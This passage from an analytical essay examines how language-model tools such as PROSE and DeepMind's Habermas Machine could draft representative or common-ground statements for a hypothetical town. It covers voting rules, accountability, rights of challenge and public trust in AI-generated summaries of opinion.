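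PROSE's slates still broke the rule according to those predicted ratings. The researchers compared each slate with 100 other statements that PROSE had considered, and between 5% and 19% of these alternatives gave some group grounds for complaint, against 13% to 68% for the simpler methods. The slates also look rather odd. In one slate of 14 statements, produced from reviews of a contraceptive pill, the last statement is just the word "Disappointing" and many statements are near-duplicates.

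### Checking the slate against the town

The proof is about ratings, which in practice are the model's predictions. Boehmer and colleagues checked these predictions against real votes on Polis, and for 43 of 51 users the model gave higher average ratings to statements the user had voted for than to those they had voted against. Errors that all point the same way would do more harm than scattered ones, because they could hide a whole group's complaint. There is some sign of this in the related task of writing one common-ground statement, where *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) found that models did worse than a voting rule for conservative voters, and sometimes worse than a random choice.

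The town office could find such errors by asking residents to rate the finished slate alongside some alternatives, preferably written by people who dislike the slate. If 200 residents all rate one alternative at 5 or higher and the statements assigned to them below 5, the slate has failed. Fish and colleagues suggest that the operator should then run the process again, or choose a slate from statements that people have actually voted on. The process then does no worse than an ordinary vote on submitted statements, whatever mistakes the model makes. I think this is the best safeguard in this line of work, and it takes little work in a town of 1,000. It would also partly answer the objection that nobody can inspect how the model arrived at its statements.

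The proof also covers only the people whose opinions went into the process. If the office surveys 100 residents at random, the weekend supporters need 20 places in the sample to have a claim. They are a fifth of the town, so they would fall short in nearly half of such samples. Online panels have further problems. Fish and colleagues' abortion sample matched the country by gender and past vote but was too young. They also had to discard several responses that chatbots had apparently written, including one that contained the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o". A larger random sample would help, as would a second sample recruited differently. In a town this small, the office could also ask everyone.

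*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how a guarantee for a sample can carry over to a whole population, in the case of chatbots that consult simulated people before answering a contentious question. Under its assumptions about how people's ratings work, the number of simulated people has to grow only with the logarithm of the population, so a country needs few more than a city. In return, the guarantee allows some slack in both the size of a group and the ratings it can demand. It also weakens as the simulations differ more from the people they represent. The experiments used no ratings from real people, so they show only how well the chosen answers represent the other simulations. Anyone using the method for the town would have to survey residents to measure the gap between them and their simulations, which Pew's digital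 twins suggest could be large.

Finally, the condition covers only statements on the topic, and the operator chooses the topic. In the chatbot trial, every statement had to name the most important rule for personalisation, which was awkward for anyone who didn't want restrictions. Seven people felt poorly represented, and three of them thought that the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the risks to privacy. If the office asks how to manage traffic on the main street, the condition doesn't guarantee a statement about benches, even if 600 residents care most about them. The office could test for this by running the process with two differently worded questions and comparing the slates. It could also end the survey by asking residents what the question left out, and if 300 of them write "benches", it should ask a different question.

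## Asking the represented to endorse a common statement

A council often wants one statement that residents will endorse together, though a slate of five may suit a divided town. The most direct way to find out whether residents will endorse a statement is to show it to them and ask. If they accept it, they can fairly call it theirs, whoever drafted it, much as people adopt a petition by signing it. Its authority then comes from their endorsement, even if the draft matched nobody's original opinion.

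The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for writing group statements, is probably the best-tested attempt at this. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on free and equal citizens giving each other reasons.

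### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, and each question takes them about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. The Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats the drafting and the count to get several statements.
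4. The participants read those statements and rank them, and the same rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank these too.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election in step 3 therefore uses predicted votes, and only the later rankings come from people. An operator who skipped those rankings to save time would have a forecast of what people might endorse, which is preference matching again.

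The predicted election still matters, because participants never see a statement that loses it. In the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of the system's designers warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

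### What the participants preferred

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

The system's lead over the amateur mediators is modest. This test left out the critiques, so neither the system nor the mediators could revise their statements. The system's statements were also about a fifth longer, and participants tended to prefer longer ones, although they still endorsed the system's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators needed several minutes to write a statement and the system needed seconds. For a town with 1,000 letters, that difference may matter more than the lead in endorsement.

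The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of experiments, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. So the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the system that had received the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. People still ranked the statements made with the critiques higher.

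Perhaps the best evidence of endorsement comes from a survey after each discussion. In 67% of cases, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. In 60% of cases, they said the discussion hadn't changed their view. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases, participants said their view hadn't changed but still preferred the group's wording to their own.

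### Less division, and more weight for minorities

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group's members on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching from the minority to the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39% in the first set of experiments.

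Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups with a human mediator seem to have converged similarly when the mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, whether a human or a language model.

To measure minorities' influence, the researchers used software that places each text on a line between "yes" and "no", then estimated how far the minority's opinions had moved the statement towards their end. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first statement suited the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

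Participants, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. So the statements made concessions to the minority while some of its members were joining the majority. The weights show only where a statement falls between yes and no, so a minority could have a weight of 0.36 and still find that the statement left out its main reason.

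### Counting the town's rankings

Suppose the town office asks residents to rank three statements about the main street, and both large camps consider weekend closure a tolerable second choice.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Keep it open | Close it at weekends | Close it fully |
| 200 | Close it at weekends | Divided | Divided |
| 400 | Close it fully | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |

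As in the example for Habermolt, weekend closure beats each alternative by 600 to 400, so it wins under the Schulze method even though only 200 people put it first.

Only 200 residents belong to both majorities of 600. The office could therefore truthfully write that a majority prefers weekend closure to each alternative, but not that 600 residents want it.

The voting rule also matters a great deal. Many ranked elections eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes. Here that rule would remove weekend closure immediately and leave its supporters to choose between the extremes. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) stresses that the same rankings can produce different winners under rules that are each defensible. DeepMind chose the Schulze method for a practical reason. A model that writes 16 drafts will often write several that are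 nearly the same, and under this method they don't split the vote.

A fairly small change in second choices would also change the result. If 101 of the 400 supporters of full closure considered weekend closure a sell-out and ranked it last, keeping the street open would beat weekend closure by 501 to 499. Residents could also do this for tactical reasons. The designers acknowledge in the 2026 essay that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it.

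### A statement that everyone can accept

Now suppose the model adds a fourth statement, "The street should be safer." Everyone ranks it second, because endorsing it requires no concessions. It beats both keeping the street open and full closure by 600 to 400. It beats weekend closure by 800 to 200, since both large camps would rather sign something harmless than a compromise that requires them to concede something. The new statement therefore wins the election, even though it is the least informative of the four.

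A statement such as "the street should be safer" would do even better if residents ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them, as participants did in DeepMind's experiments. All 1,000 residents might agree with it completely, and the council would then have a unanimous statement that doesn't mention cars.

The system's designers, Tessler and colleagues, acknowledge in the 2026 essay that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They add that the system's statements were informative in small groups. The earlier experiments offer some support for this, as outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. But the judges weren't asked whether a council could act on the statements, and five people can usually agree on something more specific than 1,000 can.

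The designers illustrate their main proposal for large groups with a town of 1,000 residents. They would divide the residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and find common ground at each. The system would then merge the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make mistakes easier to find. It's less clear that the process would prevent bland statements. Most tables would contain people from both large camps, so many might settle on "The street should be safer" before any merging began.

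A better remedy may be to change what the statement is for. In the 2026 essay, common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. It can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The town's statement might then be:

> We agree that the street should be safer and that disabled passengers need access by car, but we disagree about whether other cars should use the street. Weekend closure is the first choice of 200 of us, and it beats either alternative in a head-to-head comparison.

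People on every side could accept this as accurate, and the council would learn far more from it. The office could also reject any draft that leaves out what should happen to cars on weekdays and at weekends, though a model would probably still produce bland answers.

Even a good common statement leaves 400 people who want the opposite of what another 400 want. Lazar and Manuali argue that reconciling such conflicts requires, in practice, fair and transparent decision procedures, and that language models shouldn't replace them. They would keep the models out of formal decisions and use them to strengthen public discussion. An endorsed statement about safety could be useful in that discussion, since it might lead the council to build a crossing that nobody objects to while the argument about cars continues.

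### The objection from Habermas

Habermas objected to the use of his name. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"*, a blog post from April 2025, reports that he told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that the name apparently served promotional purposes. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service.

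Tessler and colleagues credited Habermas with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, replies that this misunderstands Habermas, who asks people to be open to agreement, which is different from expecting them to reach it. Someone who argues with a neighbour in good faith has to accept that the neighbour might convince her, but a good discussion can still end in disagreement. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the kind of agreement the system generates. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's argument as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as its goal.

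This criticism is valid because a ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the statements, so the system cannot report that the group couldn't agree. DeepMind's participants did rate how strongly they endorsed each statement. An operator should publish those ratings along with the winner, because a statement that most people reject isn't common ground even if it wins the count.

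Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always in private. When people change their minds, he thinks the cause must be the machine imposing a potential agreement on them, since they have exchanged no arguments.

"Imposing" seems too strong, because the participants can criticise the statement and choose between versions, and they learn some of each other's reasons through the text. The man who drives his mother to the pharmacy could write about her wheelchair, and a supporter of full closure could then read a draft that mentions disabled passengers. But she couldn't ask him whether a parking space behind the pharmacy would be enough, he wouldn't have to answer her, and neither would learn that the other was willing to listen.

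DeepMind's experiments can't show how much this matters, because none of the groups held an ordinary conversation. Tessler and colleagues describe the comparison groups as exchanging views directly, but their members only rated each other's written opinions. The study therefore shows that a mediated statement reduces division more than reading a few paragraphs does, but not how it compares with five people talking in a room.

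In the 2026 essay, the designers defend private mediation by arguing that people may be more honest when nobody is watching. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had affected the outcome. The designers concede that the method may fail to build trust and empathy, and that an agreed plan could later run into trouble without them. They also say the system's statements are proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, and aren't meant to be binding policies. This partly answers the complaint that the machine treats agreement as final, but the town office would still have to treat the statement as a proposal by letting residents reopen the question after it came out.

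Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of holding a utilitarian idea of fairness, in which the best statement is the one with the highest total predicted agreement. That criticism fits a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings. With a total, a resident could gain influence by exaggerating how much she hates a statement. Rankings prevent this but, as the count for the town shows, they also leave the council without information about how strongly she feels.

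### Whether there is anyone behind the "we"

Members of a citizens' assembly may meet over several months. Revel and Pénigaud argue that they come to see themselves as a group with a common purpose, and that they take responsibility for the assembly's proposals both individually and together. People who write separately to a language model do neither. The result is collective in that it combines their judgements, but they did not make it as a group.

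The difference would show if the council received "We would support closing the street to cars at weekends" and asked whether "we" would also accept a charge on delivery vans. An assembly could meet again, discuss the charge and give an answer that fits its earlier statement. The five or 1,000 people who endorsed the generated statement have no way to reply together. The office could ask the model, but the model would only predict their answer. The office could also repeat the process, but nothing would ensure that the new answer was consistent with the old one.

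Revel and Pénigaud draw on List and Pettit's idea that a group agent has to be "conversable", meaning that others can deal with it as they would with a person who has a fairly stable position and can explain it. A residents' association is conversable when its committee keeps to its decisions and can say why it made them. A coalition such as ISAIAH, which worked out its position over years of meetings, is a stronger example.

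This argument limits what a generated "we" can do, but it doesn't make endorsement worthless. People who sign a petition aren't a group agent either, yet a council can still learn from it that 800 people want a crossing. But nobody can negotiate with a petition or hold its signatories to a promise. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think generated statements deserve attention for their content, not as the voice of a united group. They compare these statements to a compass, which helps a society find a direction without fixing the route.

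An existing group could also provide the missing agent. If the residents' association used the Habermas Machine to draft a statement, then debated and adopted it at a meeting, the association would stand behind it. The software would then be a drafting tool, and the statement's authority would come from the association's own procedure.

### How far an endorsement reaches

A resident who reads the final statement and accepts it has ratified it for herself, but what she has ratified depends on the question the office asked. She can prefer the statement to the other drafts without agreeing with it, and neither preference nor agreement gives the office permission to send it to the council in her name. DeepMind's participants answered questions about preference and agreement, so an office that wants to speak for people should also ask whether it may send the statement in their names.

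Merging statements from many tables makes the endorsement weaker. Suppose eight of the ten people at each table accept its statement, eight of every ten tables accept the merged version, and eight of the ten larger groups accept the final one. Then only 512 of the 1,000 residents accepted their table's statement and belong to both a table and a larger group that accepted the later versions. Even they may have read only their own table's statement. The office would have to show everyone the final version before it could say that they had endorsed it.

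Extending the statement to people who took no part requires a further argument, usually one based on sampling. If 200 randomly chosen residents go through the process and 160 accept the result, the office can estimate that about 80% of the town would accept it too, give or take five points. But this estimates what the other residents would accept after going through the same process, which they haven't done.

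People's views after discussing an issue can differ a lot from those of the population they were chosen to represent. In the spring of 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. A statement in favour would then have had a narrow majority among the participants but, if they resembled the country as intended, only minority support in the country. Revel and Pénigaud make the same point about deliberative polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. The results describe a more informed public and can't be attributed to the whole population, because most people haven't had the discussion.

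Sampling also works only if the people who take part are like those who don't. Revel and Pénigaud estimate that 8% to 13% of people invited to citizens' assemblies usually accept. Using AI may skew the sample further. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, high endorsement among those who come will partly reflect their trust in the system. Apart from the 200 in the virtual assembly, most of DeepMind's participants were volunteers from an online research platform.

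The other way to reach absent residents is for the elected council to authorise a randomly chosen panel, before the process starts, to speak for the town on this question within stated limits. The panel's endorsement would then count for more than its members' own opinions. That extra weight would come from the council's mandate, not from the model's skill at finding common ground.

A small town can avoid much of this difficulty by asking everyone. The office could send the final statement to all 1,000 adults and let them accept it, reject it or propose a change. Zaghouani has designed a more elaborate version, still untested, in which participants can first challenge any clause that misrepresents them and then vote on whether to ratify the statement. Each person could normally make three challenges per round, and people whose views are rare in the group could make more.

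Residents should vote on the complete statement even if they have already approved each clause. As the swimming pool example showed, a majority can accept every part of a statement and still reject the whole. One objection should not block the statement, because requiring unanimity would favour statements like "The street should be safer" over more useful ones.

Suppose 620 people accept the weekend statement, 150 reject it and 230 don't reply. The office can send it to the council as the position of 620 named or counted residents, and print the other two figures beneath it. If it writes only "we", it in effect attributes the statement to the 150 people who rejected it. Revel and Pénigaud warn that once a single text passes for exactly what the people want, others can use it to silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

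## Who answers for the statement, and why those who lose should accept it

Suppose the council closes the main street at weekends, partly because 620 residents accepted the weekend statement. One of the 150 who rejected it runs a bakery. She had written to the town office about her Saturday deliveries, and she wants to know why the statement didn't mention them. She could ask the office, the councillors, the company that sells the model or the model, but only some of them could do anything about it.

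According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. In one, representatives explain what they did and why. In the other, the people they represent can punish them, for instance by voting them out. Mansbridge doesn't want to rely on punishment alone, because it often doesn't work. She also divides explanation into two kinds. Narrative accountability goes one way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes an opinion. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, and so find out whether they still want the same things.

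The office could give a one-way account by publishing a note on how many letters it received, which model it used, what instructions it gave and which points it left out. For a two-way account, an official would have to meet the baker, hear when her deliveries arrive, and be willing to change the statement. The note is cheaper and reaches people who can't come to meetings, but it covers only the questions the office thought of.

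Governments can fail to give even a one-way account when they don't use AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined whether governments that consulted the public about AI showed what they had done with the replies. Colombia's government said that citizens' comments had "improved" its AI roadmap, but the final version, released six days after the consultation closed, had the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. Australia's government took about five months to publish a report on what it had heard and how it was responding, so people who had sent in comments could at least compare them with the report.

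### Asking the model for its reasons

The baker could also ask the model why it left out her deliveries. It might reply that few letters raised the issue. Like a delegate's explanation of its vote, this reason could be plausible but have nothing to do with how the model wrote the text. The model could also give a different reason tomorrow, and nothing would hold it to the first one. The reply is still somewhat useful, because anyone can check it by counting the letters that mention deliveries. If an official counts them and signs the answer, the baker has an account from someone who must answer for it.

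Lazar and Manuali point out that people who summarise consultations can answer for their errors, while models can't. But the office can answer for the model, as it would for a clerk, by correcting the text, rewriting the instructions or no longer using the system. It may still find errors harder to explain, because a clerk may remember why she skipped a letter, while an office that used a model has only the records it kept.

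People can also put pressure on the office by means other than voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven mechanisms for constraining unelected international bodies, and several would work in a town. The council can reassign the official in charge or cut the office's budget, other towns can stop buying the software, and the local newspaper can embarrass those involved. All of these put pressure on people, who can then change or remove the model, so the statement should carry the name of an official with the power to withdraw it.

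### A count that the losers can repeat

Lazar and Manuali also ask what reason the losing side has to accept a model's statement, a problem that would remain even if a conscientious official answered every question. When a town votes 600 to 400, the losers can watch the count, repeat it, and understand how the votes led to the result. That gives them a strong reason to accept it, though a weaker one if they lose every time. A model that turns letters into a single position follows no explicit rule for combining them. The losers can't see how it got from the letters to the statement, rule out the model's own bias, or be sure that nobody hid an instruction to the model in one of the letters.

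A model's accuracy isn't enough reason for the losers to accept its statement. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) compare a mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct to a vote count that is demonstrably accurate but impossible to audit. They consider both unsuitable for a binding process, however well they perform. In practice, the losers might also have trouble telling an accurate system from a rigged one.

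The office could publish the letters with names removed, along with its instructions and the exact version of the model. The baker could then check whether her letter went in, and whether the office had told the model to play down complaints from businesses. This would catch lost letters and slanted instructions, probably the easiest ways to distort a statement. It wouldn't explain what the model did with the letters it received.

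Running the model again helps a little more. Lazar and Manuali note that a different random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, would probably lead to quite different results. An operator that keeps a copy of the model and fixes the seed can often reproduce the text, even if no one can explain why the model produced it. But *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* holds that such methods are in tension with democratic demands even when people have the seeds.

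Varying the seed is more informative. If the office runs the model 100 times on the same letters and 97 drafts favour weekend closure, the result probably isn't due to chance. If only 55 do, the office shouldn't publish one of them as the town's position. But all 97 drafts could share a bias, much as Claude nearly always repeated its predictions of people's votes, including the wrong ones.

The best reply to the inspectability objection is to have the model draft statements and let people choose among them. The Habermas Machine's final rankings come from participants, and a known rule picks the winner, so the losers could recount the result if the operator published the rankings. They still couldn't see how the model produced the drafts, but they can't see how a councillor came up with a motion either. People regularly accept votes on such motions, partly because they can propose amendments.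 Residents should therefore be able to put their own statements on the ballot. Otherwise they can vote only for what the model wrote. The objection is much weaker against a model that only suggests wording than against one that weighs opinions.

Syed and colleagues apply a similar idea to an earlier step, choosing the arguments each voter reads before voting. Their published rule uses only who endorsed which argument and the links people have drawn between arguments. A language model may label the reasons in an argument when somebody submits it, but its author can dispute the label before any voter sees the argument.

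Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated polls. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected arguments' coverage of the reasons in circulation was only about 0.035 below that of the best possible selection, so a secret ranking system could have done very little better on this measure. But when every submission contained real reasons, a random selection covered about as much as the rule did. The rule was also open to manipulation. When a coalition flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with a safeguard. The simulations also did not show what a town would lose by writing a new statement without a model. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* generally favors a simpler algorithm, even at some loss of quality, unless the decision is frequent and low-stakes.

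### Tracing a sentence to its contributors

The baker originally asked about one missing point, and a recount wouldn't answer that. Zaghouani proposes that participants should be able to ask what their contribution influenced and why a particular clause is in the statement. Software would split the statement into short clauses and score how closely each one resembles each contribution. It would then remove the most likely sources and have the model write the clause again. If the clause changed, those sources probably mattered. A participant might learn that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78.

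The removal test is needed because similar wording doesn't prove that a letter influenced the statement, but the test can also miss influence. If 50 residents wrote about parking, removing any one letter would probably change nothing, and the office might tell all 50 that their letters had no effect. The office would have to remove the letters as a group, and repeat each test several times to separate the effect of the letters from random changes in wording.

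A test by Overney and colleagues suggests that such links may be hard to get right. Members of their team checked 20 of the generated stories about school zones and rated them readable 99% of the time, but judged the citations correct only 55% of the time. The 55% figure is uncertain, because the checkers agreed with each other less about the citations than about anything else they rated. The stories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may well do better. Even so, a wrong link is arguably worse than none, because readers may take its presence as proof.

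Tracing can also expose people. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage participants from speaking candidly, and a night cleaner without legal papers would have good reason to worry. The office could give each writer a private code to look up her own letter, and show everyone else only how many letters supported each sentence.

### An experiment in which everybody lost

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether software could strengthen it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform to vote on three proposals: raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions, and having companies strongly prioritise domestic workers over foreign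 ones.

About half the participants had already given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI. About half, including some of those interviewed, used a display that arranged interviewees by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal and played recordings of their experiences. All the participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

Among people who hadn't given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34 and the sense of being heard by 0.29, though the evidence for these two is weaker. People's views on the policies didn't measurably change.

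The display raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, where the estimates imply a rise of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that's right, a town that interviews its residents at length may find it harder to console those who lose. But the interviewed participants had returned for a second session while the others were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

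To make everyone lose, the researchers chose the profiles that each person saw so that the crowd appeared to disagree with them. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the display increased people's trust in results that the researchers had fixed. Participants in one group speculated, correctly, that the percentages weren't real. One of them then heard their own recording in the display and concluded, also correctly, that the profiles were genuine.

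Surveys like this one measure the trust people feel. A process deserves trust if people would still have good reason to rely on it after learning how it works, and the process studied here would have failed that test. A town office could use the same kind of display honestly, with every participant included and a count anyone could check. It could also use the display to make a rigged result easier to accept, and a survey of residents' trust might not reveal the difference.

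A tool can also make people feel more heard without telling them whether anyone has listened. Users of the tool for reading council comments in Ann Arbor and Seattle felt more heard afterwards, but their agreement that people who comment can influence the council hardly changed, from 49% to 51%. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* explains that the tool contained nothing about how councillors had voted or whether comments had changed their minds. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the tool may have made people feel more heard.

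Fulay and colleagues interviewed 22 participants afterwards, and many wanted to see who had voted for what. Some wanted more than a count, and one complained that "because the majority of people supported this" is no reason at all, since it doesn't address whether the policy is good for business. Lazar and Manuali are probably right that a visible count helps losers accept a result, but some will also want an explanation.

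### When readers learn that a model wrote the story

Overney and colleagues also tested how people react to learning that AI wrote what they have been reading. They analysed answers from 198 parents across the United States, who each read four stories about school zones. Some read generated stories that focused on experiences, opinions or both, while others read lightly edited excerpts from what real people had said. At the end, the researchers asked the parents whether AI had written the stories and then told them the answer.

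| What the parents read | Percentage who thought AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| Generated stories, mixed | 48 |
| Generated stories, mostly experiences | 39 |
| Generated stories, mostly opinions | 33 |
| Excerpts from real people | 28 |

The parents rated their trust in the voices behind the stories only before learning who wrote them, so the study can't show how far trust fell afterwards. When they described their reactions in their own words, many reported no change. Others found the stories less credible but still useful as examples of what parents think. Some were upset, and one wrote, "I feel I have been scammed." Several parents who had read the real excerpts trusted them more after learning that people had written them.

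The 21 school community members the researchers interviewed were much more accepting, and only five criticised the use of AI. They knew how much feedback there was to get through and that people had checked the stories. They were also talking to a researcher, which may have made them more polite than parents typing anonymously.

The town office should disclose its use of a model, even though this may reduce trust in the office, because residents can't judge whether a statement deserves their trust without knowing how it was made. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies of disclosure, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which revealing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that used it. But a change in trust doesn't prove that the text is better or worse. The parent who felt scammed thought the stories were "made up", although each one drew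 on real people's accounts, and more than a quarter of those who read real people's words took them for AI. A label that explains which parts came from residents, which came from the model and who checked the result would probably serve readers better than "written by AI".

### A right of challenge for the town

Disclosure alone doesn't give residents a way to object to what they learn. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that described the Canadian government's public register of AI systems as a place where people could look systems up but not challenge them. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a real right to challenge needs clear rules about who may use it, an impartial review by a fixed deadline, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals and their results.

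Here is one way the town could meet these conditions. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested these rules or deadlines.

Any adult resident may object within 21 days of publication, whether or not she wrote to the office. An organisation may object on behalf of people who can't safely give their names. The objection goes first to the official named on the statement, who has seven days to reply. A resident who isn't satisfied then has seven days to appeal to a panel of five residents chosen by lot, none of whom works for the office. The panel decides within 14 days, so the whole process takes seven weeks at most.

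During those seven weeks, the office labels the statement "open to challenge". Councillors may read it, along with the letters and the voting figures, but they may not cite it as the residents' view or use it as grounds for closing the street. If a decision can't wait, the council can act on its own authority and say so.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that people who contest AI systems challenge what the systems produce, the rules inside them, the decision to use them for a given purpose, and the conduct of the institutions that run them. The town's panel should be able to deal with all four kinds of challenge, which would also cover many of the complaints about content, procedure and power that Salkin describes.

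| Target of the objection | Example | What the panel could order |
|---|---|---|
| The text | It leaves out Saturday deliveries | A correction, or a note printed beneath the statement |
| A rule behind it | The office told the model to find a compromise | A new draft with different instructions |
| Its use | The council cancelled a public hearing because it had the statement | A hearing before any vote |
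| The office's conduct | The office ignored earlier corrections | An outside review, and no new statements until it ends |

One person should be able to get an error corrected, but a new draft affects everyone who accepted the old one, so the panel might require 30 signatures before ordering one. Zaghouani suggests requiring support from, for example, 20% of active participants to reconsider a whole text. In his example, 12 of 200 participants argue for disability access. They could challenge individual clauses, but forcing a reconsideration would take 40 people. His four-hour target for reviewing a challenge might suit a live online discussion, but a town has to allow more time for people who work nights.

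If the panel corrects the statement in a way that changes what it commits residents to, the 620 who accepted the original haven't accepted the new version, so it would have to go back to a vote. A note about deliveries printed beneath the statement would not require one. Opponents of closure could also use objections to cause delay. Giving everyone the same 21 days to object limits this, because later objections can't restart the period.

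Silence doesn't mean approval here either. The school district's website invited visitors to share what the stories had missed, but only one person responded in four months and 2,183 sessions. The office could also pick 20 letters at random, call the writers, and ask whether the statement treats their letters fairly.

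## What different public uses require

A resident who has 21 days to object to a statement at least knows which office published it. Much generated text about public opinion reaches people with no official's name on it and no way to object. How much authority such a text needs depends on how people use it.

### Asking a chatbot what people think

Someone who has just moved to the town might ask a chatbot whether residents want the main street closed. She wants a fact, so the answer needs only evidential authority. Many users would assume the answer has it. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they at least somewhat trust the accuracy of AI-generated information on subjects such as elections, public services and climate change.

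That trust is risky when a chatbot has no survey to draw on, because different models can describe very different publics, as they did in Pew's test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives another example. On the question of whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's simulated respondents were about half a standard deviation less trusting than the real ones, and GPT-5-mini's were about half a standard deviation more trusting. Depending on her app, the newcomer might be told that people are more suspicious or more trusting than they are.

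Models do well on some questions. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate what people in 125 countries believe about others' willingness to give money for climate action. The best model, a version of Claude, came within about 5 percentage points of Gallup's survey results on average, about as close as ordinary statistical models. The estimates were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries, where surveys are probably also scarcer.

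But people underestimate how much others support climate action, so the beliefs that Powdthavee and Geiger's models accurately predicted were mistaken. A chatbot that confuses what people think with what they believe others think would spread that mistake. Reporting public opinion accurately could help, since *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties.

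OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in a 2025 version, under which models should "assume an objective point of view" and, when a user asks, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

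A chatbot can be objective about an issue without being accurate about who holds which view. It could set out the cases for and against closing the street fairly and still leave the newcomer thinking that the town is evenly divided, whether or not it is. The opinion-spectrum rule suits a campaigner who wants a speech in favour of full closure. She can give that speech as her own, but the rule doesn't entitle her to begin it with "we, the residents". OpenAI also wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from app developers, so what a chatbot says depends a good deal on those instructions.

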